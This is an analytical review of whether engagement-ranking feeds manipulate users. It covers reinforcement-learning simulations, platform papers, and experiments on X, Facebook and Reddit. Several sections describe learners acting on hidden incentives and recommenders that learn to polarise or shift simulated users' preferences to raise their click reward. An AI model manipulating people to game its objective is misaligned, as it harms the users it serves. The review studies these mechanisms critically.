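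Yet they also proved that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it only gently, a result they call Goldilocks' law. Both results apply to objectives set in advance. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when continually updating the objective would prevent catastrophe.

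## When does a recommender gain by changing its users?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that people's values are fixed. Russell goes further: he thinks a feed's recommender system also changes its users to make them more predictable. Whether that would raise the system's score depends largely on how far into the future the score extends.

A myopic recommender chooses each item for the next response only. It has nothing to gain from changing a user, because the benefit would come later and would not count. A long-horizon recommender chooses for the total over many responses, usually by means of reinforcement learning. It values an item roughly like this:

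value = expected clicks now + γ × expected clicks later

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later clicks count. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, meaning it counts only immediate clicks. At higher values, the second term includes any later clicks that result from the item changing the user, even if no engineer thought about changing users.

Suppose a feed can show balanced or provocative items. A new user clicks on a balanced item with probability 0.30 and on a provocative one with probability 0.25. But each provocative item has a 0.2 chance of permanently turning the user into someone who clicks on provocative items with probability 0.60. A myopic system shows balanced items, because 0.30 is more than 0.25.

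A system that counts clicks over ten showings selects provocative items instead. Ten balanced items yield 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 clicks. With provocative items, the chance that the user is still unchanged at showing t is 0.8^(t−1), so the expected clicks at that showing are 0.60 − 0.35 × 0.8^(t−1), and the ten showings add up to 4.44. The first provocative item yields 0.05 fewer expected clicks than a balanced one, but it has a 0.2 chance of raising the expected clicks from the other nine showings from 2.7 to 5.4, an expected gain of 0.54.

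If the chance of conversion is only 0.01, that first item gains 0.027 of a click later, which is less than it loses when shown, and ten provocative items yield 2.65 clicks. Over ten showings, provocative items increase total clicks only if the chance of conversion is above about 0.035.

| Showings counted | Balanced items | Provocative, 0.2 chance of conversion | Provocative, 0.01 chance of conversion |
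|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.44 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 16.2 |

So the incentive depends on how easily people change and on how many showings the system counts. Even with the 0.01 chance, provocation pulls ahead at the 33rd showing, and a person can watch 33 short videos in one sitting. But the example assumes that converted users never change back and that annoyed users never leave. It also gives the system the probabilities, which a real one would have to learn from messy data.

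### Predictable or easily pleased?

In this example the system makes users less predictable, although Russell says it makes them more so. If we guess that a new user will not click on a balanced item, we are right 70% of the time. Once the user has changed, the best guess about a provocative item is that they will click, and it is right only 60% of the time. Users also become less predictable in Russell's example, where a user goes from clicking on five posts in a thousand to fifteen. Guessing "no click" was right 99.5% of the time before the change and 98.5% afterwards. In both cases the platform gains because the user clicks more.

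Predictability also helps the system choose posts. If it can tell which few out of thousands a user will click on, it can fill the feed with them. But this matters to an engagement score only because it leads to more clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, puts the point better. It describes an incentive to shift preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". Some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content suits them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

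Models that estimate the probability of each click are scored on accuracy, so they score better when users' clicks are easier to predict. Because their predictions help decide what users see, these models too could in principle improve their scores by changing users.

### What happens with simulated users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how a system scored on the accuracy of its click predictions can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience to make them easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the learning method never leads the system to act on it, as they expected of myopic training. They note that the same problem can arise wherever engineers train a system on human feedback, which would include chatbots.

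Their experiments show that a learner can start acting on a hidden incentive without anyone intending it. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses it half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round, so a myopic learner should refuse, and ordinary myopic learners did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier were collecting the rewards when the learners were compared. Even without this selection, setting γ to 0 did not reliably make a learner myopic. A common algorithm with that setting cooperated most of the time in three runs out of five, because its previous and current moves were usually the same and it credited the current move with what the previous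 one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing readers an article raised their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the top story became less likely to return. With the selection step, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests drifted faster and further than under ordinary training. The audience typically became a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The researchers had built some drift into the model, so they found only that selection increased it, and only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. The site also shows that a feed can make its audience more uniform by driving some readers away, without changing anyone's interests.

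Companies do something similar to the selection step when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one that brings the most users back. Even if every prediction in the ranking formula is myopic, the procedure for choosing its weights may still favour versions that change people in profitable ways. This is an inference from a toy model, though, and choosing among a handful of versions probably favours such changes much less strongly than automated selection over many rounds.

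In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) reward a recommender for clicks. It shows a simulated user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on any other. Whenever partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

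The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation. It learned much the same strategy for every partisan user. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it worked out what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly articles from the other side, which the user seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side and collected the extra clicks. It did the same with partisan users it had not been trained on, but not with the centrist, whom it could not polarise.

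This is nearly the reverse of the mechanism Russell describes, since the system makes people more partisan by showing them the other side rather than more extreme versions of their own. The strategy also gained little over a crude rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for comparison, which recommends the first ten articles at random and then sticks to the source that has done best, though the rule's random phase must have polarised some users by chance.

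They consider this a reason for more concern, because the learning process kept settling on manipulation when a safer policy was about as good. That's fair, but the result also suggests that manipulation adds little to finding out what people like. They also chose a simple version of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. The larger versions that a real platform would need have no such guarantee, so they might never find that strategy.

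In a master's thesis inspired by this work, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr does not claim that such manipulation is happening, or even that current systems could do it. And if an operator sets out to polarise people, an objective that rewards polarisation isn't misspecified from the operator's point of view.

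Carroll and colleagues' paper is the study that Russell cited to the Senate, and all of its users are simulated. Each user's taste is represented as a direction, like a compass bearing. Each item also has a direction, and users get more value from items whose direction is closer to their own. All users start with tastes near 130°. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection and the user picks an item, partly at random. The user's taste then shifts towards one that would make the content they have come to expect more satisfying. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people to some extent choose their own preferences.

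By design, users in the model choose less randomly in some regions of taste than in others. If a recommender moves them to one of the less random regions, they pick what suits them more reliably. Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. They scored the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which the paper treats as their "natural" development.

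| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users ended up with items that they would have found worthless at the start. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, though less far. The last row shows what happened when the researchers added the other two scores to the objective, which reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to where they began.

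A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly but overrated the manipulative one. It estimated that the unpenalised long-horizon system scored 1.28 by users' original tastes, when the true score was −0.08.

The study has a serious limitation as support for Russell's claim. Its authors say that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice. The study shows that the mechanism can work, but offers no evidence about how often it does. It supports little more than Russell's more careful wording to the Senate, that simulations "suggest" manipulation.

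Not every change in taste is harmful. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using a random feed as the standard for natural change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that made this happen would benefit that author, yet the penalty could count the change as harmful. They want systems to learn which changes people would welcome, though they admit that a recommender might then try to alter those wishes too.

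### How far ahead do real platforms look?

Most ranking formulas that platforms have described appear myopic, because they score each post by the likely responses to that post. The best-documented exceptions are at Facebook and YouTube.

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's reinforcement learning software and its use for notifications. The earlier system predicted clicks and "meaningful interactions", and sent a notification if the weighted score was high enough. Facebook's engineers were dissatisfied with it because it missed effects that appear long after the decision to send. The replacement estimates the long-term value of sending and of not sending, with rewards for activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. It retrained daily on data from people who had received its notifications. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement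 in activity but don't say how far into the future its estimates extended. They trained a related system, which notifies people who manage Facebook pages, on data spanning several weeks so that it could learn which managers would stay active over the long term.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the clearest public account of the infrastructure such a system needs. That account shows that Facebook used long-horizon learning on real people, but for the narrow decision of whether to send or drop a notification. This might well change how often someone opens the app, but it is hard to see how it would change their politics.

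A tool in Facebook's software bears directly on Russell's argument. Before engineers train a model, it checks whether the system's actions affect anything that predicts later rewards. If not, a simpler method will do. Long-horizon learning is therefore only worth using where a system can alter its own future conditions. Those conditions may be as ordinary as how many notifications someone has had today, but they could also include the user's interests.

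YouTube applied the method to choosing videos. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) give its horizon as 4 to 10 hours. The system credited a recommendation with rewards for activity, such as clicks and watch time, within that period. It was one of many systems that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals, so it did not control what viewers saw.

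With a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, the system can credit a video with the rest of an evening's viewing, but not with a change in someone's politics over months, as in Russell's example. It could still change a viewer's politics a great deal if each small step also lengthened that evening's viewing, but then the evening's viewing would be enough to explain its recommendations.

People at Google saw moving users as an attraction of the method. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, quotes Minmin Chen, the paper's lead author, saying that "we can really lead the users towards a different state". The remark is less sinister than it sounds, because "state" is a technical term in reinforcement learning and the stated aim was to broaden viewers' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. That is still an attempt to change users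 for the sake of engagement, though it is the opposite of narrowing their tastes. YouTube officials denied that the site's recommendations steered people to more extreme content, according to a New York Times report quoted in Hmm Daily's *shocking youtube defense makes no sense* (2019).

Engineers are still developing the approach. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (July 2026) builds on YouTube's method and optimises over a user's whole session. Its system cannot experiment on users while it learns, so it relies on records of what earlier recommenders did. A system trained this way can learn a manipulative sequence of recommendations only if the records already contain something close to it.

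### Would noise and immediate clicks swamp the effect?

Zach Freitas-Groff, who posted the 2021 forum question about Russell's evidence, thought that noise and immediate clicks would swamp any gain from changing people. He added in the discussion that changing someone's outlook probably takes prolonged exposure. A system would have to recommend many videos to do this, and the clicks on those videos should affect its score far more than anything the viewer does differently afterwards.

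YouTube's paper supports his point about noise. A full calculation would account for how a new recommender leads users into different states and then makes different choices there. Chen and colleagues left this out because it made the estimates too erratic. Their system therefore rates a video largely by what followed it under the recommenders already running. It can learn that a video tends to come before a long evening of viewing, but it is poorly suited to finding a new plan with several steps.

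Small effects are easier to detect through noise when they are averaged over an enormous audience. YouTube detected a 0.07% increase in viewing time in one live test, and the largest gain in the paper was 0.85%. Neither figure measures the benefit of looking ahead, because the old and new versions in each test had the same reward and the same horizon. But if changing users raised viewing by 0.1%, a company of YouTube's size could detect the increase and might well keep the version that caused it.

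The closest thing to a test for immediate clicks is a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. In it, a crude rule that found what users liked and repeated it did about as well as manipulation. This favours Freitas-Groff's view, although the simulation had only five users and three news sources.

But feeds can do the harm Russell describes without any incentive to change people. If new users in the ten-showing example clicked on provocative items with probability 0.35 instead of 0.25, those items would get the most clicks from the start. A myopic system would therefore show them immediately, and after ten showings it would have converted 89% of users. A long-horizon system would show the same items and convert the same number.

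Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They modelled a recommender designed as if users' tastes never change, although those tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The recommender can't plan to change users because it doesn't represent changes in their tastes. Even so, the more it favoured items that had already done well over new ones, the more it could polarise users' tastes.

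Freitas-Groff's objection therefore weakens Russell's explanation more than his warning, because in both versions the objective leaves out what happens to the user. But the system changes people as a means to a higher score only in the long-horizon version, and that is what makes feeds look like a small-scale case of the machines Russell fears. If provocative posts simply get clicks now, feeds are an example of a bad proxy with serious side effects.

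### What data could tell the two explanations apart?

A company might be able to tell from its own records whether its system gives up clicks now to gain more later. If the system is changing people for later gain, it will repeatedly show some users posts that it predicts they are less likely to click on, and their engagement will rise afterwards. If it shows provocative posts only because they get more clicks immediately, this pattern will not appear. The analysis would have to allow for posts shown to try out new material or add variety, since these also reduce immediate clicks.

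An experiment would be more convincing. A company could train two recommenders with the same reward, one myopic and one with a long horizon, and randomly assign users to them for several months. The company would periodically show all users the same posts and record their choices. If tastes shifted more in the long-horizon group, the long horizon would be the cause. If they shifted equally in both groups, pursuing immediate clicks would be enough to explain the change. Researchers would also need to track users who left, because a feed that drives moderates away can appear to have radicalised those who remain.

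Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a stricter test, under which a system exploits its influence if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected what users want. A company could approximate this test by retraining its system on simulated users with fixed tastes. The reliability of the result would depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and Carroll and colleagues' learned model underestimated the damage even when users behaved exactly as the researchers had programmed them to.

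The same records could settle whether users become more predictable or just easier to please. Russell's claim, taken literally, implies that the system gets better at predicting which of the available posts a person will choose because the person has changed, not because the system has more data about them. If people click more often but their choices are just as hard to predict, they have become easier to please.

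The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram compared two ways of ordering posts, so it cannot show whether any effect comes from the recommender looking ahead.

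## What have studies of real platforms found?

Researchers have run large experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, and the results support some parts of Russell's argument much better than others. There is good evidence that X's algorithm promotes angry and hostile posts, including political posts that users say they would rather not see. The algorithm can also change users' opinions. But when researchers switched a platform's algorithm on or off, users' dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

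Most of these studies give their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts usually differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. To study polarisation, researchers usually measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, each rated from 0 to 100. This differs somewhat from Russell's claim that feeds push people towards more extreme views, because someone with moderate views can still detest the other party.

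### What do feeds promote?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined Twitter's algorithm over two weeks in February 2023. Two of the researchers, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the simulation study that Russell cited to the Senate. The team recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the algorithm's selections to be angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD) than the most recent tweets. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

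The researchers used followed accounts for comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows furious commentators will see furious posts in any feed, so only the extra anger can be due to the algorithm. The comparison is still imperfect. Dean Eckles, a social scientist quoted in an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that simply comparing two rankings of the same content can be misleading. Milli and colleagues caution that past recommendations influence whom people follow, and that people may write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them. Both feeds would then contain some anger that the algorithm had encouraged, so the comparison would understate its influence.

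For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded more than 268,000 posts from each of X's two feeds in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common and those from entertainment accounts 21%. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts 3%. X's algorithm was therefore not politically neutral in its effects, although Russell told the Senate that these algorithms are neutral. The figures do not show whether somebody at X wanted that tilt or whether conservative posts drew more responses.

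YouTube's recommendations seem to work differently. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many critics had believed that recommendations led viewers down a "rabbit hole" to extreme videos. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the rabbit hole theory in 2024 with automated accounts. Some copied the viewing of real people, while others started with the same history and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, especially if their history was very partisan. The researchers studied YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so they could not test the version that Russell knew when he wrote *Human Compatible*.

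### Do users want what the algorithm picks?

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they rated. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. So people spent more time with the feed whose political tweets they liked less, as we would expect if engagement is a poor proxy for what users want. This difference in preference is small, though, and does not extend to everything in the feed.

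Ranking by stated wishes also has a drawback. From the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, the researchers picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much towards the other one. If a platform replaced engagement with survey answers, its users might be happier with their feeds but hear less from people they disagree with. However, a platform has far more than twenty tweets to choose from and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

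*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' feeds with their deeper values. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and collected both of their feeds. The accounts that people followed posted material in keeping with their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with those values.

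The researchers think replies are largely responsible. People sometimes reply to a post because it annoys them, and the algorithm treats the reply as a sign of interest. In an article for Stuff, the researchers wrote that the algorithm learns most strongly from replies, and that the posts it promoted clashed with Democrats' values more than four times as much as with Republicans'. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, and Ziv Epstein, the lead author, saw a meaningful conflict with people's values specifically in replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news report, is therefore too broad in stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

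Epstein's team observed users without changing their feeds, so they could not prove that angry replies caused the algorithm to promote more of the same. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed their explanation. He said the system for predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", and that X had recently multiplied its influence by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold. He gave no data, but if he is right, engineers greatly reduced the problem by changing a weight in the ranking formula.

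Unlike Russell's explanation, this one doesn't require the algorithm to make people more extreme or more predictable. The algorithm exploits reactions they already have. For example, someone who keeps arguing with posts they hate generates engagement for the platform without changing their views.

A feed that followed users' values would look very different from X's. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then reordered people's X feeds according to the values they had chosen. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which feed had been reordered, though this was harder when they had adjusted several values at once. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.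 Sorting posts by almost any unrelated quality, such as length, would also give a correlation near zero, so this result does not show that X's feed works against people's values.

### Do feeds change people's politics?

Academics and Meta together ran the largest tests, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The results appeared in July 2023, days after Russell had told the Senate that nobody could run such experiments. They included the three-month test of chronological feeds that cut the time people spent on both platforms, which covered more than 20,000 users on each. The chronological feeds contained a different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no change in users' polarisation or political attitudes. In other experiments they removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements, and again detected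 no effect on polarisation.

Critics objected to Meta's role, since outsiders depended on the company for access and data. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed during the experiment. If so, the researchers compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less untrustworthy news than usual. Their findings could still be correct, but they would be a poorer guide to Facebook in normal times.

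In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built a video site that resembled YouTube and skewed its recommendations to imitate filter bubbles and rabbit holes. This too had little effect on participants' views on policy, though their exposure was short.

Researchers have since found ways to experiment on real feeds without the companies' help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these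 posts became about 2 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer. Milli and colleagues note that moving the posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

This experiment tests only the effect of hostile posts, but X's algorithm also promotes entertainment and many other things. Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty.

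Switching the algorithm on did change opinions, however. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions.

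Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced its new users to conservative activists, and some began to follow them. Anyone who later returns to a chronological feed still sees posts from those accounts, so removing the algorithm does not undo its influence. This could also explain why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no effect. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Only 1,206 participants had started with that feed, and the plausible range for the 0.12 SD effect is 0.04 to 0.21.

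This is the best evidence so far that a platform's own algorithm changes what its users think. The algorithm may also have made the parties more divided on the issues, since Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift while Democrats hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this reliably. It is also unclear how much the algorithm changed what people wanted and how much it showed them accounts that already suited them. Russell's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum had raised this distinction in 2021.

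### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The broadest independent experiment came from Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited researchers to design better ranking algorithms, offering $60,000 in prizes and a trial on real users for the winners. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Jonathan Stray of CHAI led the project. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem on incomplete objectives, was a judge and a co-author.

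The team tested three winning algorithms and two of its own choosing. One of the team's choices moved up posts and comments that expressed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other also moved down insults and moral outrage. Two of the winners replaced political posts, either with posts likely to interest both parties or with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The third added news from 95 reliable outlets. A browser extension applied these changes to Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025, while a control group kept the ordinary feeds.

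On average, the new algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The two most successful, which added news and moved down hostile posts, each reduced it by a little over 0.04 SD. The overall result is only narrowly statistically significant. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell by about 1.5 points, which narrowly misses significance on its own.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point change to the average rise in American polarisation over two and a half years. This comparison makes the change sound larger than it was, because the typical gap between the ratings was about 40 points. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of eight or nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. A platform that made the same changes on everyone's phone might have a larger effect.

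The project also shows that outsiders can run large experiments without the companies' help, but the work is slow and expensive, which is why they rarely attempt it. The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ measurably from those who stayed.

The table compares the main experiments on affective polarisation.

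| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and academics, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram: algorithmic to chronological | Over 20,000 per platform | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: hostile posts moved up or down | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points colder or warmer to the other party |
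| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit: five new algorithms | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Down 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 points |

The top two rows compare a platform's algorithm with no algorithm, while the bottom two compare it with rankings that researchers designed to change people's feelings. Changing a feed can reduce polarisation even if the original feed did not cause it.

### Do feeds affect wellbeing?

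Individual posts affect how people feel while reading them. In Milli and colleagues' study, tweets chosen by the algorithm made readers angrier (by 0.27 SD), more anxious (0.12 SD) and slightly sadder (0.09 SD), but also happier (0.12 SD). The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that people return to sites that make them feel good.

Changes in ranking have had no measurable effect on people's general wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in life satisfaction when they switched X's algorithm on or off. Stray and colleagues used a standard five-question survey about mood, energy and rest, and estimated an average effect of almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations. This rules out all but a very small average effect from the changes they tested.

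Leaving a platform altogether may have a larger effect. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found that their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 SD. But deactivation also removes messages from friends and the time spent scrolling, so the study can't isolate the effect of ranking. The experiments by Milli's and Stray's teams included only adults, so they offer no direct evidence about teenagers.

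Participants given less polarising feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported slightly worse experiences than people with ordinary feeds, by 0.038 SD on questions about meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting or harmful content. The algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this difference. Adding news was also one of the two most effective ways to reduce polarisation, so it involved a trade-off between lower polarisation and user experience. The algorithm that moved down hostile posts reduced polarisation with no significant loss in user experience.

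### What can short experiments miss?

Each of these experiments compares people who live in the same society at the same time. Suppose engagement ranking rewards hostility so strongly that politicians and journalists become more hostile, and this makes the whole public 5 points colder towards the other party. People with chronological feeds would also become 5 points colder, because they follow the same politicians and journalists. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find no difference, even though the algorithm had done considerable harm.

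Slow changes are also hard to detect. Most participants had used these platforms before the experiments began, and a change that takes five years will hardly show in seven weeks. On X, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had introduced, so people who switch to a chronological feed are a poor substitute for people the algorithm never influenced.

Stray and colleagues think effects across a whole platform would be larger than those they measured, because less polarised users share less polarising material and people who post for a living would adapt if constructive posts reached more readers. They also argue that their experiment was long enough to capture lasting effects on individuals, because users usually adjust to ranking changes in about three months. But the three-month estimate comes from the industry's experience of how people use platforms, and political attitudes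 may take longer to settle.

The fact that an experiment could have missed an effect is not evidence that the effect exists. If researchers would have found no difference whether or not the algorithm had made the whole country more hostile, their result should not change our estimate of that harm. The effect could be zero, or the algorithm could even reduce hostility, for instance if years of angry posts eventually made people tune out politics. It would be just as wrong to multiply a 1.5-point change over a few months into a 15-point change over several years.

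Better evidence would require comparing whole communities. For example, a platform could introduce a new ranking formula in some countries or regions before others, and researchers could track hostility among users and non-users for several years. This would capture changes in what politicians and journalists post as well as in what each user sees.

### Which of Russell's claims do the results support?

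Studies strongly support Russell's engagement claim as a description of what feeds mostly do, but "maximise" is too strong. People use the platforms more with an algorithmic feed, and posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. But when Stray and colleagues reranked X for quite different purposes, people spent 0.32 more minutes a day there (about 11%) and also responded to more posts. If X's algorithm had been maximising either time or responses, changing it should not have increased both. On Facebook, the new algorithms reduced time by about 7%, as we would expect if Facebook's ranking was already close to maximising engagement.

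Russell's polarisation claim is contested. Hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party, and at least one major platform has promoted such posts. Yet the experiments that compared whole algorithms with chronological feeds found no effect on affective polarisation, and the other experiments found only small effects. Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising for about four decades, so the trend began long before social media feeds existed. Feeds may have contributed to it, but these experiments fall far short of supporting Russell's statements about the resurgence of fascism or the collapse of the social contract. They also took place almost entirely in the United States, so they provide little evidence about the European Union.

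These experiments did not test the manipulation claim. Gauthier and colleagues showed that an algorithm can change users' opinions, but not that it had learned to do so to increase later engagement. The increase in engagement on X could have come entirely from more appealing posts.

Milli's, Gauthier's and Stray's teams also did not measure whether users became more predictable, which is central to Russell's account. The data for a first test may already exist. Stray and colleagues logged 196 million items that participants saw over six months, and 84 million engagement events such as likes and shares. Researchers could train one model on each person's early choices and another on an equal number of their later choices, then check which better predicted what the person did next. They would have to account for changes in the available posts, since the election alone could make people's choices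 easier or harder to predict. If predictability rose more under the ordinary feeds than under the new ones, that would be the first direct evidence from real users for Russell's account.

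## Is engagement the wrong objective, or the one the company wants?

X's algorithm promotes angry political posts that users say they would rather not see. On Russell's account, this results from a misspecified objective. But if those posts bring people back and earn X advertising revenue, the algorithm is doing what the company wants. Many critics of the technology industry therefore object to calling feeds misaligned. They blame business models and corporate power, and think "misaligned" makes a decision about money sound like an engineering mistake.

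### The case against calling it a mistake

Justin Rosenstein helped create the like button as an engineer at Facebook, hoping it would connect friends. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026), he says it went wrong because of "economic misalignment", meaning that addiction makes more money than connection. He contrasts this with technical alignment, which concerns the gaps between what people want, what they ask for and what they get. His example of a technical failure is a machine that is told to clean a house and floods it with bleach. Even if that fault were fixed, Rosenstein says owners would ask their machines to do "whatever the economy rewards".

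The media scholar Nick Couldry goes further in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026). He writes about the most advanced AI models and does not dismiss the fear that they threaten human survival. He notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described how hard it was becoming to check what these models are doing. Yet Pachocki proposed only to pace the development of self-improving AI, which he considered the only way to stay at the frontier. Couldry treats this reasoning as a symptom and writes that "the disease is capitalism". He thinks a deep conflict with the goals of human life is inevitable when companies develop very powerful computation almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency. If he is right, changing a feed's objective will achieve little unless the objective of the company that owns it also changes.

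*The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, asks who "we" are when people talk about aligning AI with what we want, and answers that for now "we" means private companies. It criticises "intent alignment", the researcher Paul Christiano's term for an AI that tries to do what a human wants, because such an AI would carry out a person's bad intentions. The definition also assumes that the intention is clear and undisputed.

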